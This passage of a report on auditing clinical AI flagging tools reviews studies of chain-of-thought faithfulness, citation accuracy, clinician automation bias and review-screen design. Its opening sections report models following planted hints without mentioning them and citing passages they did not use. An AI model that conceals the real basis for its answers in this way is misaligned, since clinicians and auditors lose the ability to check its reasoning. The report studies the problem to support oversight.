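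The same researchers also added hints to the questions. When the hint named a wrong answer, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. A patient record can contain similar hints, such as "rule out CKD" on a test order. An auditor can add that phrase to a healthy patient's record and see whether the AI flags CKD.

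Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medically important words in questions for 14 models. In a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, they changed "acute" to "chronic", but a model still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. On average, 72.9% of such edits neither appeared in the written reasoning nor changed the answer. Two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of a sample of edited questions, so keeping it was usually reasonable, but the reasoning should have addressed the new wording. Most of the models were small, and the researchers could not read the reasoning of the commercial ones.

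*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports larger differences between models. It tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on general rather than medical questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A simple keyword count found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' intermediate reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. If a vendor displays only a summary of the reasoning, the hospital should ask for the full text when it investigates an error.

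Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that failing to mention a hint does not make reasoning unfaithful. A short text has to leave things out, and in some of their experiments models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time when allowed more computation. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the written steps. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may exaggerate the problem, but consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. Under either view, an explanation that leaves out the kidney clinic doesn't help an auditor find Tool B's error. Yet in 14 of the 35 medical AI papers that Barez and colleagues examined, central claims depended on the written reasoning being faithful.

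To test whether a model used the passages it cites, Wallat and colleagues pasted a few words from its answer into a passage that did not support the answer. If the model then cited that passage, it was probably matching words instead of using the content. This happened in up to 57% of cases. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a smaller model and a control without the pasted words. The rate was 9% to 15% on questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on questions based on other web pages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker, but cited the plot of a Batman cartoon because it contained four pasted words, even though the correct source was still available.

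Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that developers had trained by rewarding correct answers. These versions' citations were no more faithful, so a developer cannot rely on such training to make citations faithful.

### Whether medical citations support their statements

A source may not support the statement it is cited for, regardless of what caused the answer. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to measure this. A language model writes questions from medical web pages, and the model under test answers them and cites sources. The system then splits each answer into single statements and checks them against the sources.

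The study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the automatic check agreed with the consensus of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs. That version counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, even if the model had cited a different source for it. Clinicians would want a stricter test, because they need to know which source to open.

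In the largest expert evaluation, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts made 80,482 annotations on 200 questions and 800 answers. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval. The experts listed the facts that a good answer needed, then checked whether each fact appeared in the retrieved passages, the cited passages and the answer.

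| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages the model cited that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant retrieved passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Statements citing a relevant passage that were factual | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Statements citing an irrelevant passage that were factual | 95.2% | 85.3% |
| Answers that were fully factual without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
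| Answers that were fully factual with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

Many problems began with the search for relevant passages. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. In one case, the software retrieved text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy for a question about the plant, and Llama used that text in its answer.

GPT-4o's statements were nearly always factual even when the cited passage was irrelevant, so a true statement is weak evidence of a good citation. A passage counted as relevant only if it contained one of the facts on the experts' list, so an irrelevant passage could still support a minor statement. After Kim and colleagues improved the search and filtered the results, 36.3% of the passages Llama cited in a separate set of cases were still irrelevant.

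Both studies tested models that are now old on general medical questions. A tool that searches one patient's chart has less text to choose from and may do better or worse. The hospital can measure this by sampling flags and having a clinician judge whether each cited passage supports the statement attached to it.

### Whether clinicians need explanations at all

Hildt describes an unresolved dispute between people who consider explanations essential in medical AI and others who see only a limited role for them. Arguments against requiring explanations often use drugs as a comparison. For example, doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials show that it works, even though they don't fully understand how. A hospital could judge a flagging tool the same way, by requiring evidence that it is accurate and improves care. Unfaithful explanations strengthen this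 argument because they can lead a clinician to trust a flag for a reason that played no part in producing it.

The next patient takes the same drug that researchers tested in a trial, but software changes with updates, and its accuracy can depend on local habits such as which clinic bills for a visit. Tool B might do very well in a validation study at a hospital where nearly everyone at the kidney clinic has CKD, then fail at a hospital whose kidney clinic mainly treats kidney stones. A doctor also can't tell from a tool's average accuracy whether a particular flag is wrong.

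Supporters of validation can answer that hospitals should test the software locally and repeat the tests after each update, and that the experiments in the kidney example exposed the problem with Tool B without relying on its explanation. This is a good answer for a hospital, but a doctor with one patient and a few minutes can't run 20 tests.

One of Hildt's cases shows why accuracy alone is not enough. In Copenhagen, software analyzed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests without giving a reason. On recorded calls, it found more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomized trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who did not. Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may have contributed, along with poor training and false alarms, but no study has tested these possible causes.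 The trial is therefore better evidence for testing people and software together than for adding explanations.

How much an explanation matters depends on the flag and on who is using it. For a chronic kidney disease (CKD) flag, a doctor mainly needs the relevant passages from the record, because they can confirm or refute the diagnosis regardless of why the software raised the flag. A faithful explanation, meaning one that gives the software's actual basis for the flag, is more useful to an auditor because it helps predict which patients the tool will get wrong. A deterioration score has no diagnostic criteria to check it against, so the main reason to act on it is proof that it works for similar patients.

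## How often clinicians follow a wrong suggestion

A wrong flag usually does harm only when somebody acts on it, so an auditor needs to know how often clinicians accept wrong flags. Figures from studies of wrong software advice range from 6% to 80%, partly because researchers count different things.

### Early findings

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed studies of automation bias from several fields, focusing on healthcare. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* reports that the review covered 74 papers and found "a fairly robust and generic effect". In the medical studies, clinicians abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Possible causes included inexperience with the task, heavy workload, trust in the system and screen design. Goddard and colleagues also noted that people mostly performed better overall with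 decision support, and that researchers often overlooked the new errors it introduced.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

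| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results include no readings made without a suggestion. Radiologists scored about 80% when the suggestion was correct, so the drop when it was wrong reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

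In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers had some suspicion in 11 of 30 readings without AI and 23 of 30 with it, so the false marks account for 12 of the 23. Very experienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

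Doctors trained in AI can still follow its wrong suggestions. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions.

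Physicians given the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Only three of the six suggestions contained errors, so if performance on the other three cases was unaffected, first-choice accuracy on the altered cases was about 29 percentage points lower, twice the overall difference of 14.4. Some physicians avoided the errors because they didn't consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

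*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) describes a study in which participants accepted or rejected AI recommendations, much as a clinician does with a flag. The 68 participants came from a paid online panel, and 59 identified themselves as nurses and 9 as physicians. Each read 21 short cases, 11 of them with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and learned after each decision whether the AI had been right. They accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%), even though they trusted these less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The 50% rate may not apply to doctors, since most participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily diagnose patients on their own.

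*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most similar to flagging a condition in a patient record. It used real notes about children and software that underlines sentences matching the criteria for autism, then suggests a diagnosis from the criteria it has found. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four cases, two of them with the software. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees never reached the correct answer, while fully trained clinicians did so 66.7% of the time. The published percentages imply only ten such decisions, four by trainees and six by fully trained clinicians, too few for a reliable rate. Clinicians were highly confident whether the software was right or wrong, so an auditor can learn little from a clinician's confidence in accepting a flag.

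### Which rate to use

One of the lowest figures, 7%, comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with an AI prediction on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the share of tumor cells needed for direct DNA sequencing. The 7% is the study's automation bias rate: in 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, a participant who had been right the first time gave an estimate on the wrong side of 25%, where the AI's prediction also was.

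The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start, and none of those could have produced this error. The rate should be calculated only from assessments in which the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, but Rosbach and colleagues do not report how many there were. They do report 234 assessments in which the AI's prediction was further from the truth than the participant's first estimate. Dividing 38 by 234 gives 16%, but this is only a rough guide, because a prediction can be less accurate than the participant's estimate and still be on the correct side of the 25% cutoff. The researchers published the participants' answers, so readers can calculate the exact rate.

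Some of the 38 reversals may also have nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, and the study had no second round without AI to show how often that happens.

Rosbach and colleagues note that the 7% rate falls within the 6% to 11% range in the earlier review. This is weak evidence that clinicians in different specialties behave alike, because a rate calculated from all assessments also depends on how often the software is wrong.

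Suppose an auditor reviews 1,000 flags and finds that 200 were wrong. Clinicians had accepted 60 of those 200, along with 760 of the 800 correct flags. The same 60 errors can produce three different rates:

| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags accepted ÷ all wrong flags | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% | How often do clinicians follow a wrong flag? |
| Wrong flags accepted ÷ all accepted flags | 60 ÷ 820 = 7.3% | How many accepted flags are wrong? |
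| Wrong flags accepted ÷ all flags | 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6% | How often does a flag lead to an accepted error? |

To find out whether clinicians catch errors, the auditor should divide the number of wrong flags they accept by the total number of wrong flags. If an update reduced wrong flags from 200 to 20 in 1,000 and clinicians still accepted 30% of them, accepted wrong flags would fall from 6% to 0.6% of all flags, even though clinicians were no more careful. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents who read breast images, also uses only cases with a wrong suggestion and counts the answers that match it.

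Calculated this way, the experiments still differ, but less than the headline figures suggest:

| Study | Participants and task | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | At most 80% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | At most 55% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Trainees and trained clinicians, real notes | 6 of 10 |
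| Choudhury and colleagues | Mostly nurses, short written cases | 50% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Mostly senior pathologists, tissue images | Roughly 16% |

The mammography figures are upper limits because they count every wrong rating, including any that differed from the one the software suggested. The pathology figure is low partly because it counts only people who were right before they saw the suggestion, while the other studies include people who would have made the same mistake without the software. An audit of live flags has trouble excluding such people too, because clinicians rarely record an opinion before they see the flag.

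Clinicians can also follow advice partway. When the AI was less accurate than the participant, the pathology results fit this formula:

final estimate ≈ 2.2 + 0.64 × own first estimate + 0.30 × AI prediction

A participant who first said 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would, on average, move to about 27%, which is over the 25% line. An audit log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would not show this influence. For example, a doctor might reject a flag for severe malnutrition but record moderate malnutrition, a diagnosis they would not have considered without the flag.

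### Experience, time pressure, workload and earlier accuracy

Clinical experience offers some protection. The most experienced readers did best in both the mammography and the aneurysm studies, and senior pathologists relied less on the AI than junior ones. But very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* also describes evidence that familiarity with a technology can have the opposite effect, leading clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information. Audits should therefore include senior staff.

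Time pressure seems to make the errors larger, but it is unclear whether it makes them more frequent. In the pathology study, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. Participants followed wrong advice across the 25% line in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a difference in frequency. It only partly supports FDA's view that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

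The nurses and physicians who had 45 seconds per case accepted 50.5% of wrong recommendations, and those who had no time limit accepted 49.5%. The two groups read different cases, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of time pressure.

The evidence on workload comes mostly from outside medicine. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Clinicians on most hospital wards work under those conditions. But Rosbach and colleagues cite research on electronic prescribing indicating that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, possibly because the output is hard to check, so a flag that takes ten minutes to verify could be a problem even on a quiet day.

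Clinicians may also check a system's suggestions less carefully if it has usually been right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, they are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are handling several tasks at once, and their shift is ending. The experiments give only limited support for an effect of past reliability. The nurses and physicians saw four correct recommendations before the first wrong one, but only 28 of 68 (41%) accepted it, below their average for wrong recommendations. In a chest X-ray experiment described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

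The source of the advice may matter less than expected. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or a human expert.

### Conditions the tool does not flag

Clinicians may also miss a condition because the software has not flagged it. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A possible reason is that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect in routine screening could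 be quite different.

A missing flag may mislead clinicians less in patient records than in screening images. Screening readers know that the AI has checked the whole image for one disease, so they can take an unmarked image to mean that it found nothing. A doctor who opens a chart without flags may not know which conditions the software looks for, and might conclude nothing from their absence. The risk is greater with a well-known alert for a single condition, such as sepsis, because staff may come to expect a warning whenever a patient has it.

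An auditor who reviews only flags can't find conditions that both the software and the clinician missed. The relevant rate is the share of conditions missed by the software that the clinician also missed. To estimate it, the hospital has to review charts of patients who had no flag. It also needs to compare the results with the period before the tool was introduced, or with wards that don't use it, because clinicians miss some conditions without any software.

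### From experiments to live systems

Most of these studies used images or short written cases, so clinicians might follow wrong flags in patient records more or less often than they followed wrong suggestions in the studies. Some differences should make wrong record flags easier to reject. A clinician can settle many record flags by looking up a date or a laboratory value, whereas interpreting a shadow on a mammogram requires judgment. A treating doctor also knows the patient and is responsible for the outcome.

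On the other hand, a written case presents all the facts in a few lines. In a real chart, the result that disproves a flag may be on another screen, and a busy doctor may not look for it. The experiments also contained far more errors than a good tool should make: 12 of 40 in the mammography study and 11 of 21 in the nurse study. Frequent errors give participants good reason to stay alert. A hospital therefore shouldn't use any of the experimental rates to estimate its own.

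Data from patient care are scarce. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease care, describes a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly interpreted as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong interpretation in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners. The acceptance rate has the right denominator because it includes only wrong interpretations. However, an electrocardiogram is easier to check than a long record, because the clinician can compare the software's reading with the full tracing.

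### Correct alerts that staff ignore

Clinicians also reject correct advice. The nurses and physicians rejected 112 of 680 correct recommendations (16.5%), or 13.2% after excluding 26 missing answers that the researchers had counted as rejections. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult written cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this.

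In hospitals, the number of alerts gives clinicians another reason to ignore them. After too many false or unimportant alerts, clinicians tend to dismiss new ones or stop reading them, which is called alert fatigue. The experiments above were too short to measure it.

The Epic Sepsis Model produced so many false alerts that it could have caused alert fatigue. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, Sánchez reports, or about seven false alerts for every correct one. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, so staff who waited for an alert would have been late to treat most patients with sepsis. The evaluation measured the model's accuracy, not how staff responded to its alerts.

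An auditor can measure this failure by dividing the correct flags that clinicians rejected by all correct flags. In the example of 1,000 flags, clinicians rejected 40 of the 800 correct ones, or 5%. Counting unopened flags separately helps, because a clinician who never saw a flag did not judge it. A low acceptance rate for wrong flags is reassuring only if clinicians accept most of the correct ones, since staff who dismiss every flag never follow a wrong one. Raising the threshold for flagging a patient usually reduces wrong flags, but the software will then miss more patients who have the condition.

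## Which ways of reviewing help clinicians reject a wrong flag

Research suggests that clinicians who can see the basis for a suggestion may still not notice when it is wrong. FDA's criteria are based on the assumption that they will.

### Explanations of a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. For six patients they also saw an AI model's ratings, and for three of those six the model was deliberately biased. One biased version rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, a colored overlay on the chest X-ray that marks the areas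 that most influenced the rating.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the models moved that figure, in percentage points:

| Model | Rating only | Rating with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that difference could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heat maps might help moderately, but even a 7.2-point gain would not recover the full loss.

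Some heat maps showed the model's bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which the model highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density is a clue to age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

An evidence passage such as "eGFR 54, March 3" is easier to interpret than a heat map because clinicians don't need to know how the model works. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the suggestion took less effort than solving the task alone. A link to a laboratory result could make checking a flag that easy. But a physician can still misjudge what a passage proves after reading it.

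### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this problem with CORA, an AI assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its citations. They rated whether each cited text had enough information to support CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

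Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. Thirty-seven of them improved and one got worse. CORA was usually right, though, so a physician who simply copied it would also have improved. To find out how well the physicians told good advice from bad, Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer, here 110 of 171 (64.3%).
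- **Relative self-reliance** covers decisions in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the correct answer, here 31 of 48 (64.6%).

Ideally, AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 100%. A physician who always copied the AI would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who always ignored it would score the reverse. Self-reliance is the closest measure of what a hospital wants to know about wrong flags, because it leaves out people who would have made the same mistake without the software.

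Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | Desired response | Saw a supporting citation | Saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

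Citations therefore seemed to help when CORA was right and do harm when it was wrong. The bottom row rests on only 48 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% for the 8 of 23 and 79% to 100% for the 23 of 25. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the gap's true size is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the citations caused the gap. Perceived support was the physician's own judgment, made after seeing CORA's answer, so the researchers could not assign it at random. Physicians who already doubted their first answer may have been more likely to see support in the text. A hard question could also have made the physician unsure and the citation look convincing. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would randomly pair right and wrong answers with text that proves the answer, text that only matches its topic, text that contradicts it,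 or no text.

The study had no group without citations either, so the gain in accuracy may come partly from CORA's answers alone or from a second look at the question. A second look can also do harm, as the published counts imply that 6 of the 23 abandoned answers matched CORA's.

Still, these physicians checked more carefully than most screens require. They had to judge every citation before deciding, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. Clicking a button to confirm that "the evidence supports this flag" would probably not help clinicians reject a wrong flag. With the October kidney flag, a doctor who saw two low results might well click the button. The doctor is more likely to notice that the tests were too close together if they have to answer whether the results show an abnormality lasting more than 90 days.

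Clinicians like having sources. In a randomized study by Carl, Hetz and colleagues, *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that shows references and previews of the source text. Over ten cancer cases, UroBot scored 73% for correct recommendations against 50% for ChatGPT, and 84% against 35% for how easily the urologists could verify the sources. They also trusted UroBot more. But the two chatbots differ in more than their citations, and the published abstract doesn't report how often urologists rejected wrong advice. If about a quarter of UroBot's recommendations were wrong, greater trust could have made those errors harder to catch.

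### Recording one's own judgment first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. If a clinician commits to a judgment before seeing the software's answer, that answer can't anchor the judgment.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of reviewing with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the first group was 62% accurate when the AI was wrong, and the second group was 66% accurate. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 96% and 94%. With so few participants, these differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

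Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's didn't clearly take longer. But it made radiologists reluctant to reconsider. Those who committed first revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion.

In a larger trial with human cases, physicians did no better when they committed to their own assessment before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 physicians written cases and an assistant based on GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians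 who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Committing first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for seeing the AI first. This difference became significant only after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed instructions, which raised the time for committing first to 723 seconds. The AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about how physicians handle wrong advice.

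Everett and colleagues also found that the software can anchor on the clinician's initial diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent assessment included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it received them first and 3% of the time when it did not. A flagging tool should therefore not receive the clinician's initial judgment before it produces its own assessment.

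Record flags pose a further difficulty because many concern a condition the clinician has not yet considered. The screen could show the relevant results and prompt the clinician to interpret them before it names the condition, although the prompt is also a hint. For an urgent flag such as sepsis, the delay would be hard to justify.

### Contrary evidence and reasons

Everett and colleagues' assistant also displayed a table of the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Both AI groups could see it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped or how much time it took. The argument for such a table rests mainly on logic, since a clinician who sees only supporting passages has no prompt to look for what the tool left out. A model that missed a fact when it produced the flag may miss it again when asked for contrary evidence. A simple search that lists every result of the relevant test in date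 order avoids that problem.

Another approach is to make the clinician give a reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people who had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong relied on it less than people who only saw explanations. Users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Fogliato and colleagues' review of the literature reports that such designs also tend to take longer, but gives no figure in seconds.

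The clinical evidence for these designs is weaker. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, warns that these designs can worsen automation bias and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for accepting a flag, as well as for rejecting one, seems sensible, though none of these sources tests it. If only rejection requires typing, acceptance becomes the quickest way to close the box. The reason should be short and specific, such as the criterion the record meets or fails. Otherwise staff may paste the same phrase every time.

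### Second readers and withheld flags

Some hospitals send flags to a second person before anyone acts on them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the software's output and decides whether to escalate. After its introduction, patients received antibiotics sooner, but the review does not report how many wrong flags the nurses stopped.

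In the earlier example of 1,000 flags, clinicians accepted 60 of 200 wrong flags and rejected 40 of 800 correct ones. Suppose a second reader with the same error rates, deciding independently, must agree to every acceptance. The number of wrong flags accepted would fall from 60 to 18 (200 × 0.3²), but the number of correct flags rejected would rise from 40 to 78 (800 × (1 − 0.95²)). The second reader would have to review the 820 flags the first reader accepted.

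In practice, two readers are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same passage can mislead both. Hiding the first verdict from the second reader would help. The first reader's confidence is a poor guide to which flags need another look, since Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who felt more confident while using AI also relied on it more. The two readers may also disagree. In a study of three hospitals that Nguyen and colleagues cite, reviewers agreed on when sepsis had begun in only 36% of cases.

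A hospital could instead hide flags that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three lung and heart conditions as in the 2023 study. When the system withheld a prediction, it displayed "the model defers to you".

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
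|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated despite having the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the message shown when a prediction was withheld to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. A real tool would probably do worse, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction.

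### Training and test cases

General training has had mixed results. Wrong advice made the physicians in Pakistan less accurate even though they had taken an AI course. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, which covers training without AI, describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common reasoning errors made fewer mistakes on written cases. It also cites a study in which similar training did not reduce medical students' errors.

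Training on one tool's known faults may work better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. In Jabbour and colleagues' study of withheld predictions, the 78 clinicians who had used decision support before regained all their lost accuracy, while the 181 without such experience regained only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause.

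The most direct way for a hospital to learn whether staff reject wrong flags is to test them on invented records, or de-identified copies of real ones, with flags it knows to be right or wrong. One record might contain the two low kidney results 70 days apart, and another might contain a diagnosis that belongs to the patient's mother. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* recommends simulated cases as a safe way to test clinicians and AI together before real use.

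Test cases with planted wrong flags belong in a separate training system. In a live chart, a planted flag could lead a colleague to treat the patient for a condition they don't have or a coder to bill for it, and staff might copy it into later notes. Clinicians can be told that they are taking a test, but not which flags are wrong or how many.

Wrong flags should be rare enough that participants don't expect one in every case. If 50 clinicians each review 20 flags, two of them wrong, the hospital gets 100 decisions on wrong flags. If they accept 30 of those, the true acceptance rate is probably between about 21% and 39%, though the range is wider if a few people make most of the errors. In the vignette studies, Chanda and colleagues estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, and Jabbour and colleagues told participants to expect about 20 minutes for nine cases. At that pace, 20 flags would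 take each clinician 25 to 45 minutes. Such a test can measure how often clinicians accept wrong flags, but no study cited here shows that taking it makes them better at rejecting wrong flags.

### A review screen for a record flag

The screen below applies these findings to the October kidney flag. None of the trials tested this combination of features or measured whether any single one helps clinicians reject wrong flags in patient records.

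| Feature | What the doctor sees | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| For non-urgent flags, a question before the condition is named | Every eGFR from the past year in date order, with "What do these results show?" | Experiments with mixed results: Fogliato and colleagues found less agreement with wrong AI results, Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage |
| No access for the software to the doctor's first answer | Nothing; this is a setting | Later analysis of a sample from Everett and colleagues' trial |
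| Each passage beside the guideline criterion it is supposed to prove | "More than 90 days: low results 70 days apart. Not shown." | Inference from Chanda and colleagues, whose physicians often accepted citations that could not have proved the answer |
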